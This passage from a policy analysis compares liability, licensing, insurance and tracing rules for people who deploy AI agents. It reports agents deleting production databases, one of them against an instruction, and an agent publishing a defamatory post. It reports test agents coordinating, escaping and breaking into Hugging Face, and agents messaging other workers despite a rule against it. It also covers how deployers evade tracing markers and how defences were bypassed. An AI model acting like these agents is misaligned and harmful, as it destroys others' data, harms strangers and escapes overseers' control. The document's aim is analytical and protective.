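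But suppose 20,000 of those deployers run agents that can delete other people's data or spend their money, and they cause $40 million of the damage. Licensing only them would cost $3 million, so it would pay for itself if it prevented 7.5% of that damage. The case for licensing therefore depends heavily on whether a regulator can identify the risky deployments cheaply.

Fixed costs are hardest on small firms. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) proposes a "minimal" 14-part set of controls for small and medium-sized companies, including an agent register, a data classification, an audit trail and a kill switch. Each is sensible on its own. A bank would hand the list to its compliance department, but a shop with three employees would probably ignore it or stop using agents.

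Licences can also protect established businesses from competition. A 2015 White House report on occupational licensing found that licences raised prices by 3% to 16% in the research it reviewed, and that most of this research didn't find better quality. Existing consultants would have an interest in a rule that let only licensed people set up agents.

People can also avoid a licensing requirement by downloading a model and running it on their own computer, where no company checks their credentials. Criminals would do this or use someone else's account. Honest hobbyists might do it just to avoid the paperwork, and would then lose the monitoring and updates that a hosted product provides.

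Tests of models are hard to write and quickly go out of date. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that the tests an official evaluator would need don't exist yet. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, opposes writing detailed technical standards into law because capabilities and good practice keep changing. This objection is weaker for tests of deployers, since the most useful precautions, such as separate backups and limited permissions, are decades old. A test on these precautions would probably stay current for years, though one on a particular agent product's menus might be out of date within months.

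### Graduated driving licences and crashes

Driving licences provide the best evidence on whether licensing makes careless people safer. Most American states introduced graduated licensing from the mid-1990s. Under this system, a teenager first drives only with a supervising adult, then alone with limits such as no late-night driving and few young passengers, and later with full rights.

Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling reviewed evaluations of graduated licensing schemes in *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (2011). In five studies, crashes per head of population among 16-year-olds fell by a median of 15.5% in the first year (range 8% to 27%). Part of that fall came from teenagers driving less, which was one of the schemes' aims.

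A larger American study, *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011), used data from 1986 to 2007 to compare states and periods with and without the schemes. Where a scheme limited both night driving and passengers, the rate of fatal crashes was 26% lower among 16-year-olds but 12% higher among 18-year-olds. For 16- to 19-year-olds as a whole, there was no clear difference. This may be because some teenagers waited until 18, when the limits no longer applied, and then started driving with less practice.

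Classroom training seems to reduce crashes less than limits on driving do. In a trial in DeKalb County, Georgia, that began in the late 1970s, researchers randomly assigned about 16,000 high-school students to receive driver education or none. Any reduction in crashes was small and brief. The course also led some students to get their licences sooner, which increased their risk of crashing by giving them more time on the road.

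These results support giving a new deployer's agent limited access at first. For the first month, the agent might only read files and suggest changes. It could then be allowed to make reversible changes, and later to delete files or make payments. The product could enforce these limits automatically, which is easier than enforcing passenger limits on teenage drivers.

The comparison with new drivers is weaker when it comes to what people learn from practice. A new driver gets better at steering and spotting hazards, but someone who watches an agent behave well for a month may only learn to trust it, as Summer Yue did with her practice inbox. The agent may also change suddenly when its developer updates the model. Graduated access might therefore reduce harm mostly by limiting exposure, and a product might have to return to the stricter limits after a major update.

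Self-driving cars raise a further doubt about licensing the deployer. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the policy institute Interface, points out that British law no longer blames the person in the seat for how the car drives in self-driving mode. It proposes five levels of autonomy for agents, with the user bearing most of the responsibility at the lowest levels and developers bearing more at the highest. On this view, a deployer's licence would matter less as agents became more independent. But unlike a passenger in a self-driving car, the deployer of even a very independent agent usually decides what it can access, including which accounts and files, so a test on permissions would still be relevant.

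### Drone registration and careless flying

Cheap drones, like cheap AI agents, give many untrained people access to a risky technology. On 21 December 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began requiring hobbyists to register drones weighing more than 250 grams. Registration cost $5 and involved no test.

The available numbers don't show an improvement. Pilots and others reported 874 drone sightings to the FAA from February to September 2015, before the registration rule, and 1,274 in the same months of 2016, an increase of 46%. This comparison has no control group, and more people owned drones in 2016, so registration could have made each owner more careful while the total still rose. The reports also often couldn't be confirmed, since a pilot who glimpses something at high speed may have seen a bird. Still, the figures suggest that registration alone won't stop careless use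 from growing as a product becomes more popular.

A collision in September 2017 shows what registration can miss. A hobbyist flew his drone out of sight near Staten Island, New York, and hit an Army helicopter, which landed safely. He didn't know about temporary flight restrictions in the area and had relied on the drone's app to tell him where he could fly. Investigators traced him through the manufacturer's sales records, using a serial number on a piece of the drone stuck in the helicopter.

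For agents, this suggests that product design and the developer's records could matter more than a government list. A drone app that reliably blocked flights in restricted areas might have prevented the collision, and blocking the coding agent's access to the live database would have prevented the deletion at Replit. The developer of a hosted agent also has much better records than a drone maker, because it logs what the agent does as well as who bought it.

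The FAA has required commercial drone pilots to pass a knowledge test since August 2016, and hobbyists must now take a free online one. The hobbyists' test corrects wrong answers until the person gets them right, so everyone who finishes it passes. Such a test is easy enough to require of millions of people, but there seems to be no good study of whether either test reduced careless flying. A researcher would need to know how many hours tested and untested pilots flew, and hobbyists don't report their hours. The same lack of data on use makes it hard to measure the effect of any rule on AI agents.

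Drones flown in the United States must broadcast an identifier in flight. AI agents have no common equivalent, so investigators need another way to connect an agent to its owner.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

Chocron and colleagues propose planting a marker in something the agent will read and searching AI companies' logs for it. Deployers wouldn't have to register in advance. They point out that in the break-in at Hugging Face, the victim and OpenAI were investigating separately, and nothing in the attack traffic would have led Hugging Face to OpenAI.

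Only an authorised investigator, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, could request a search. The investigator would note when the agent read the markers, and the companies that host models would check only sessions within a narrow window around that time. A company that found a match could warn or suspend the account, or give the investigator a list of candidates through the proper legal process.

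For an honest deployer's agent, the marker can be a random reference code. In the tests, the search found every code that reached the model. Some codes never reached it, because agents often shorten or summarise a web page first. When a model summarised the page, the best-placed codes still reached the agent's model more than 60% of the time. If the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer ran on a hosted model, he might have used this method by getting an investigator to put a code in a reply on the project's site.

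A malicious deployer's rewriting destroys exact codes, so Chocron and colleagues also tested markers based on meaning, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page. The investigator secretly picks five properties from a longer list, and the company looks for sessions with at least three or four of them.

| Setting | Correct session found, no evasion | After general rephrasing | After targeted rewriting | Unrelated sessions wrongly matched |
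|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the deployer knows the full list of possible properties and rewrites any that appear. This defeats the method about four times in five in conversations, which is a serious weakness because scams usually take place there. Web pages are harder to clean because they repeat the same information in many places.

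Planting more properties helps. In another test, with nine properties per conversation, the search still found 84.7% of sessions after targeted rewriting. The rewriting made the messages about twice as long and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them, which would hinder a scammer who needs to remember what the victim said.

A deployer who also knows the matching rule could discard every message with too many listed properties. At a strict setting, this would remove 84% of ordinary conversations, 46% of ordinary web pages or 43% of ordinary hacking sessions. A criminal might accept losing those messages if a few victims were very profitable.

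The false matches are a bigger problem than they look. If 10,000 conversations were running during the time window, a 1.5% error rate would flag about 150 unrelated ones alongside the right one. A stricter rule with nine properties reduces the error rate to 0.2%, or about 20 unrelated conversations, but finds the right one only 79% of the time. The result is a list of leads, and a company shouldn't suspend an account just because it appears there. (Random codes avoid this problem, since an unrelated session is very unlikely to contain one.)

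These are also laboratory results. The conversations were synthetic, and there were only 15 hacking exercises. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

The method also can't trace an agent whose model runs entirely on its owner's computers. If the agent uses a stolen key, the search will lead to the victim of the theft, as it would have with the activist who attacked political organisations. The investigator must reach the agent while it is still active, so the method can't trace one that deleted a database last week and then stopped. Tracing should work best on careless deployers who aren't hiding, and they may need only a warning to fix a runaway agent.

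### Rules and guidance for deployers

The broadest legal duty on deployers has been Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in February 2025. *The Integrator Advantage* describes it as requiring developers and deployers to make sure staff and others who operate AI systems have adequate AI literacy. Unlike the Act's duties for high-risk systems, it covered ordinary coding and email agents at work. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that governments encourage such training instead of requiring every company to provide it. The amendment in force since 27 July 2026 relaxed the duty.

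The original duty was also fairly weak, since the Act set no specific fine for breaking it and required no exam or certificate. The duty was written with employees in mind, so it was an awkward fit for a founder who runs an agent alone, and it didn't apply to people using AI at home. The trial of driver education gives reason to doubt that a course would have prevented many accidents, although learning to limit what an access token permits is simpler than learning to drive.

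The EU will also require registration, but only for the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, and only by providers of those systems and public bodies that use them. A private firm that uses a coding agent will not have to register it.

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, written for organisations that deploy agents. It advises them to limit an agent's access to tools and data before deployment, to decide which actions need a person's approval, and to train the people who work with the agent. This advice addresses the excessive permissions and missing confirmations in the incident records. But the framework is voluntary, and *AI Identity* (2026) describes it as principles-based. A careless deployer can ignore it, or may never hear of it. It could still matter in court, since judges often consider official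 guidance when they decide what reasonable care requires.

The United States has no federal law on agents' identities. *AI Identity* reports that in February 2026 the US standards agency published a concept paper on how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do, and a related government centre began work on common standards. These efforts could eventually help organisations tell agents' actions from people's. *The Integrator Advantage* cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 68% of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish the two. The paper also recommends against running a working agent through a shared account or permanently under a person's identity.

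### Approval and testing in the American bills

Three pending bills in Congress would regulate advanced AI models before their release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main condition | Who checks the model |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Independent verifiers |
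| SAFE AI Act | Compliance with government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company |
| FRONTIER Act | Published safety information and independent verification | Licensed independent verifiers |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December 2026, comes closest to a licence in the ordinary sense. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect turn the Trump administration's existing practice into law.

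Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before release. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill's sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency powers, according to a release from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

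Under the July version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a regulator would license verifiers rather than models, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The Act sets no binding federal safety standards, but developers would have to report serious incidents and could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. A supporter quoted in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, who co-led that version, says that tying the rules to large research budgets would spare smaller innovators. This partly answers the worry about protecting incumbents, at least among developers.

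The main provisions of all three bills apply to developers. None of the summaries mentions a duty on a business that only runs an agent, so Crane and Grigorev would have had no new obligations. They might have benefited indirectly if a regulator had refused to approve models that take risky actions without permission. But the bills mainly address severe dangers, and a tendency to delete databases might not be enough to block a release.

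The SAFE AI Act could apply to a company like OpenAI when it deploys its own model internally. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face and those in the UK AI Security Institute's incident were taking part in safety tests. Requiring more tests before deployment would mean running dangerous agents in test environments more often. A testing law would therefore need conditions on how evaluators, including those who work for the government, isolate and monitor those agents.

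## The four rules compared on the same cases

The PocketOS deletion, the matplotlib attack and the break-in at Hugging Face are a good test of the four rules because the deployers had little in common. PocketOS is a small firm, and the deletion harmed its customers. An anonymous individual ran the matplotlib agent, which harmed a stranger. OpenAI, the deployer in the Hugging Face case, employs some of the world's leading AI experts.

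Negligence law already applies to all three deployers. The other rules would need new legislation before they covered most agents, so the table uses a plausible version of each:

- Strict liability covers an agent that can delete other people's data, spend their money, enter their systems or publish claims about them without a person's approval.
- Keeper liability follows the German rule for animals, under which a business can escape by proving reasonable care and a private keeper can't.
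- A licence is necessary before a deployer gives an agent any of the powers on the strict liability list.

The table also assumes that the strict and keeper rules cover lost data and money. A legislature could extend the negligence rule to these losses too, so covering them is a weak reason to prefer one rule to another.

| Case | Rule | Who pays | What must be proved | Precaution it encourages | Where it fails |
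|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Negligence | PocketOS, and perhaps Railway or Cursor's maker | A careless omission, such as keeping no separate backup, caused the loss | A recent backup outside Railway | People who lost only time or money usually get nothing |
| PocketOS | Strict liability | PocketOS | Its agent caused the loss | Keeping agents away from live data | A small firm may not know what its agent can do, or be able to pay |
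| PocketOS | Keeper liability | PocketOS, unless it proves reasonable care | Its agent caused the loss | Safe settings, and logs to prove them | Customers of a careful firm bear the loss |
| PocketOS | Licensing | Nobody, apart from a possible fine | The agent had access that needed a licence | Checking a token's powers before storing it | Customers get no compensation |
| matplotlib | Negligence | The operator | A false factual claim and careless supervision | Reading posts before publication | The operator is anonymous |
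| matplotlib | Strict liability | The operator | A false factual claim by the agent | Withholding the power to publish | The operator is anonymous, and the US Constitution may require fault |
| matplotlib | Keeper liability | The operator, whose care is no defence if the agent is a private project | A false factual claim by the agent | Not leaving the agent to run alone | The operator is anonymous, and the US Constitution may require fault |
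| matplotlib | Licensing | Nobody, apart from a possible fine | The agent published without a licence | Registering, or switching publication off | Someone running their own software can ignore the rule |
| Hugging Face | Negligence | OpenAI | A missing precaution, such as live monitoring, let the attack succeed | Isolation, monitoring and acting on alerts | Most of the evidence is inside OpenAI |
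| Hugging Face | Strict liability | OpenAI | Its agents caused the loss | Safer tests, and fewer of them | It may discourage tests that protect the public |
| Hugging Face | Keeper liability | OpenAI, unless it proves reasonable care | Its agents caused the loss | Keeping records of supervision | The trial still depends on how careful OpenAI was |
| Hugging Face | Licensing | Nobody, apart from a possible fine | OpenAI broke a condition of its licence | Isolation and monitoring before a test starts | The regulator has to foresee which conditions matter |

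### PocketOS

If a court found it careless to keep no recent backup outside Railway, PocketOS would have to pay under all three liability rules. The rules would differ mainly in how much the rental firms had to prove. The missing backup is a better basis for a claim than the token, because Crane didn't know what the token could do. If PocketOS had instead copied its database to a second company every night and lost only half a day's bookings, it would probably owe nothing under negligence, or under keeper liability once it had proved its care. Under strict liability, it would still have to pay for the half-day.

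PocketOS could also argue that Railway should pay some of the damages. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps its own off-site copies in case of disaster, but that the old API command made the customer's backups look unavailable. If Railway had found a usable copy on Friday evening, the rental firms might have operated normally on Saturday. However, hosting contracts often limit such claims.

### The matplotlib attack

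Scott Shambaugh's most obvious claim would be for defamation, which covers false statements of fact that damage someone's reputation. An accusation of prejudice may be only an opinion, so he would need to find factual errors in the post. The Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that American states can't impose liability without fault for defaming a private person, at least on matters of public concern. A strict liability rule for agents might therefore be unconstitutional in a case like this.

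In Yao's analysis, the operator's share of the blame would depend on how much freedom they had knowingly given the agent and whether they had ignored warning signs. The developer might bear most of the blame if the product let an agent publish damaging claims without a review step. A user who knowingly switches on an autonomous mode takes on more responsibility, but Yao doesn't think that allowing an agent to send replies also allows it to invent accusations.

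All this assumes somebody can identify the operator. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a summary of one of Shambaugh's posts, mentions that the operator used models from several companies. Each company would probably hold only part of the record, which would make the agent harder to trace.

The damage also spread beyond the agent's own post. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, some media coverage contained quotations that an AI system had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. The publishers would be separately responsible for those quotations, whichever rule applied to the operator.

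### The break-in at Hugging Face

Nobody disputes that the agents were OpenAI's, and the company can afford to pay. The choice of rule therefore mainly affects what Hugging Face would have to prove and how OpenAI would run its next test.

Under negligence, Hugging Face would have to identify a precaution that would have prevented the attack. It could point to OpenAI's admission that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm in time. Wang and colleagues tested another possible precaution by recreating the first step of the incident, in which agents with impossible tasks began to coordinate. They ran 70 agents on an offline network and left half of them without a key they needed. When the configuration listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 without the key posted requests for help. When it listed a read-only site instead, none of the 70 posted, although the board was still running.

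In another run, 39 of 50 stuck agents posted despite a rule against messaging other workers. This suggests that removing shared services from a test is a better precaution than forbidding agents to use them. The result is only weak evidence about what OpenAI should have done, because most of these agents ran on a small Anthropic model and the experiment didn't recreate the escape or the attack.

Strict liability would spare Hugging Face this argument. It would also make OpenAI consider whether each test was worth the risk, but some of these tests benefit the public by helping OpenAI decide which safeguards its models need. Herbosch suggests that insurance schemes or public subsidies could cover part of the cost when AI benefits outsiders in this way. Licensing seems a better fit here than in the other two cases. Few organisations run hundreds of agents on hacking exercises, so a regulator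 could realistically check each organisation's isolation and monitoring.

### Harm to the deployer and harm to others

Many of the best-known accidents mainly threatened the deployer's own data. Grigorev nearly lost his course records, and Baude nearly lost his lecture notes. The risk of losing their own data gives such deployers a reason to be careful even without legal liability. In the earlier negligence example, a $2,000 confirmation step cut the yearly chance of a $500,000 loss from 1% to 0.1%. If all the records belonged to the deployer, the step would reduce her losses by an average of $4,500 a year, and she would pay for it if she knew about the risk.

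Now suppose the deployer would bear $100,000 of the loss and her customers $400,000. Without liability, the step saves her only $900 a year, so she skips it. If she must also pay for her customers' losses, it saves her at least $4,500 a year. Liability therefore matters most when other people would bear most of the loss.

Customers can put some pressure on a careless firm by leaving it, but strangers can't. Herbosch gives the example of a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car that she didn't know used AI. It makes no sense to leave her with the loss to encourage her to be more careful. Shambaugh and the travellers who found no rental car were in much the same position.

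Deployers harmed by their own agents may want to sue the developer. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a reporter who had logged OpenAI's Operator agent into his grocery account. The agent spent $31.43 on eggs without his permission. The outcome of a claim would depend partly on which American state he lived in, because states differ widely in how they treat a victim's own carelessness.

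Suppose an agent wrongly spends $10,000 and a court finds the deployer and the developer equally to blame. By Haykel's count, the deployer could recover $5,000 in 35 states but nothing in 14 others or the District of Columbia. (South Dakota has a rule of its own.) In the District and four of those 14 states, even a deployer who was 1% to blame would get nothing.

### Deployers who can't pay

Suppose a deployer has only $50,000, and her agent has a 1% chance each year of causing other people a $500,000 loss. She can't lose more than she has, so her expected liability is $500 a year. The $2,000 safeguard would reduce this to $50 under strict liability, saving her $450, and to zero under negligence, saving her $500. Both savings are less than the safeguard's price, so she has no financial reason to buy it under either rule, although it would reduce the expected harm to other people by $4,500.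 She would need about $200,000 in assets for the safeguard to be worth buying under negligence, and about $222,000 under strict liability.

Under strict liability, a deployer with only $50,000 still has good reason to take cheap precautions. In the earlier example, restricting the agent's token costs $100, cuts the risk to 0.2%, and saves her $400 a year. Many of the most useful precautions for agents cost very little, which makes the problem of judgment-proof deployers less serious than it first looks.

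Anonymity weakens incentives in the same way. A rich deployer with a one in ten chance of being identified also faces an expected cost of only $500 a year. Better tracing would raise that cost, but it wouldn't help when a deployer is too poor to pay the damages. Licences and safe defaults can work in both cases, provided the deployer can't easily get around them, because they restrict what the agent can do.

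### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists often recommend placing liability on whoever can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. Haykel thinks this will often be the developer. In the PocketOS case it was probably Railway, because neither Crane nor Anthropic could have added a delay before Railway's system deleted data.

The tests by Wang and colleagues support looking beyond the model. They rebuilt 96 incidents in 108 versions and ran five current models on them. Differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in how often agents did harm, while differences between the models explained 2%. But all five models were fairly capable, and a better one can still help. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which they tested separately on 63 versions, did harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15–35% for the other five.

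The tests also covered defences taken from the incident reports or from companies' own fixes. The table totals the results for the five models. In the "changed version" tests, the same harm was possible in a form designed to get past the defence.

| Defence | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm in the changed version | Who could install it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | Developer or deployer |
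| Limits on tools, such as restricted credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) | Hosting or payment company, developer or skilled deployer |
| Tracking where data came from and where it goes | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) | Mainly the developer |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested | Developer or hosting company, but a person must read the requests |

Each row covers a different mix of incidents, so small differences between rows mean little. Tool limits were weak in the changed versions, which matters more for malicious attacks than for accidents. In one changed version, a check scanned an agent's outgoing messages for account balances, but requesting the balances as an attached file got past it.

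Confirmation may reduce the share of tasks that agents finish. Agents built on GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence. The other four models finished a larger share with confirmation than without, but the two groups contained different tasks. A deployer therefore can't tell from these results how much confirmation would reduce the work her agents finish.

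The company that runs the service could give warnings that name the hazard. Railway may know that a volume holds a live database when neither the deployer nor the developer does. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, suggests that Railway's system could have named the service using the volume and asked for a confirmation that an agent couldn't complete alone. To do that, Railway would have to hold the first deletion request instead of carrying it out.

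The wording of a warning matters a great deal. When a note stated only a fact, such as that the tests use the live database, agents still did harm in 58–82% of sessions. Adding the consequence almost eliminated harm by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but some other models still did harm in up to 62% of sessions. Wang and colleagues also replayed the harmful step from sessions that had ended in harm, with a warning just before it. In 22 of the 49 harmful sessions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, the agent went ahead anyway. Anyone who deploys a model like that needs a limit that the agent can't override.

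Even a careful deployer would miss some hazards. Wang and colleagues ran two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, through ten rebuilt accidents with approval prompts switched off. Both agents avoided nine. In the tenth, both agents copied files that Apple's iCloud had moved online and then deleted the originals, every time, although the copies were only empty placeholders. An ordinary user would have little chance of spotting the problem, but a developer could build in a check for it.

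Negligence law can hold hosting companies and developers liable directly, whereas a rule that made only deployers pay would influence them through customers who demanded safer products. Abdelwahab writes that many of Railway's customers now arrive through an agent and have a much wider range of experience than the platform was designed for. That statement would make it hard for Railway to argue that it couldn't foresee a beginner's mistake.

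### Insurance in 2026

The minimum cover determines how much compulsory insurance helps when a deployer can't pay. Suppose the law imposed strict liability and required the deployer with $50,000 to carry $250,000 of cover. If the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out, the $2,000 safeguard would cut her premium from $2,500 a year to $250, so she would buy it. A low minimum wouldn't work. California requires drivers to carry only $30,000 of cover for injuring one person, and with that minimum the safeguard would save her just $270 a year, too little to justify buying it.

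The insurer would also need to know that the safeguard was switched on. Sending an inspector could cost more than a small firm's yearly premium, so insurers will probably have to rely on settings and logs that the agent product reports automatically. Yao suggests using such logs to set premiums, with discounts for safeguards and surcharges for systems that let agents stray from their task.

Deployers' existing insurance policies may not cover agents. Standard American general liability insurance has long excluded the loss of electronic data, so it probably wouldn't pay for a customer's deleted bookings. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injuries, property damage and defamation arising from generative AI. Each insurer decides whether to use these exclusions, so two florists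 with similar-looking policies may have quite different protection.

Other insurers see a market for AI coverage. Yao cites HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, which announced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026. No law yet seems to require the deployer of an ordinary agent to buy such a policy. Before requiring it, a legislature would have to make sure that enough insurers would sell it at a price a small firm could afford, since otherwise the requirement would work as a ban.

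Insurance is still difficult to price, and the Casualty Actuarial Society article calls the questions it discusses "uncharted waters for actuaries", the people who calculate premiums. Insurers also have to guess whether courts will make the developer or the deployer pay, a question Eastland found unsettled.

Haykel discusses a more radical option, a fund that pays victims without deciding who was at fault. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, and it has paid out more than $4 billion. A fund could help someone like Shambaugh because he wouldn't have to find the operator first. It would need rules on how much to pay for a damaged reputation and a way to catch people who used their own agents to stage attacks on themselves.

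Haykel adds that if joining is voluntary, the safest developers may stay out to avoid subsidising riskier ones. Members may also take less care if the fund pays for their accidents. The American fund for oil spills partly avoids this second problem by paying victims first and then recovering the money from those responsible. A fund for AI agents could recover money from OpenAI this way, but not from an operator nobody can find.

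### Combinations of the four rules

One possible combination is to keep negligence for ordinary use and add strict liability, with compulsory insurance, for agents that can take actions that could seriously harm others without approval. A florist whose agent only reads and labels mail would still be liable only if she was negligent. If she let it pay her suppliers from a client's account, she would be liable for its mistakes even if she had been careful, unless each payment needed her approval.

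That exception is also the main weakness, because a firm could escape strict liability by having an employee click "approve" on every request without reading any. A court could decide that such approvals don't count, but it would then have to judge how carefully the employee had read the requests, which is the kind of dispute strict liability was supposed to avoid. Deployers like Crane may also not know that their agents have a dangerous power. The law could require whoever issues a token to state plainly what the token allows, and let a misled deployer recover damages from the issuer.

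Requiring a licence for the same powers could replace strict liability where money can't repair the harm, though it would cost more to run. The two can also work together, for example if deployers must prove they are insured to get a licence. Licensed firms would probably ask for protection from lawsuits in return. American courts usually treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of care but not as a complete defence. The same approach would suit licensed agents, because a licence is weak evidence about a model that the developer has since updated.

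Herbosch proposes dividing liability between the developer and the deployer. He finds good reasons to make both strictly liable to outsiders, but rejects strict liability for deployers as too inflexible. Instead, a deployer's duty of care would rise with the information available about the agent and its limits. In simple cases where the deployer had all the relevant information, the duty would come close to strict liability. Tying the duty to information would suit non-experts and give developers a reason to explain their products. It might also tempt developers to publish hundreds of pages of warnings and then blame customers who hadn't understood them. Courts would therefore have to consider whether an ordinary customer could have understood the information.

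Yao's approach gives the developer a more specific duty. Its agents would have to ask for approval before high-risk actions, show how uncertain they are, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. A court could verify that these features existed without understanding the model. Deployers who knowingly switched protections off would bear more of the loss. Yao acknowledges that people may get used to approving requests, and that the companies most likely to be sued often control the logs.

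Haykel describes two bills from 2025 that would have reduced developers' liability in exchange for safety measures. California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against some injury and property claims if a private body certified them. Because developers would choose and pay the certifier, certifiers might compete by being lenient. The federal RISE Act would have shifted responsibility from developers to licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, for errors made while those professionals were using a product, provided the developer had published detailed information about it. That arrangement is reasonable for a hospital, but it offers nothing to a shopkeeper, who has no professional licence and may not understand the published information.

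A narrower shield would protect certified developers only from claims by their own customers, so strangers could still sue. Distinguishing harm to deployers from harm to others makes sense because deployers have at least chosen the product and can limit its access. But someone like Lemkin would have no claim against Replit even though his agent had disobeyed him, so lawmakers would need to add an exception for agents that violate a clear instruction.
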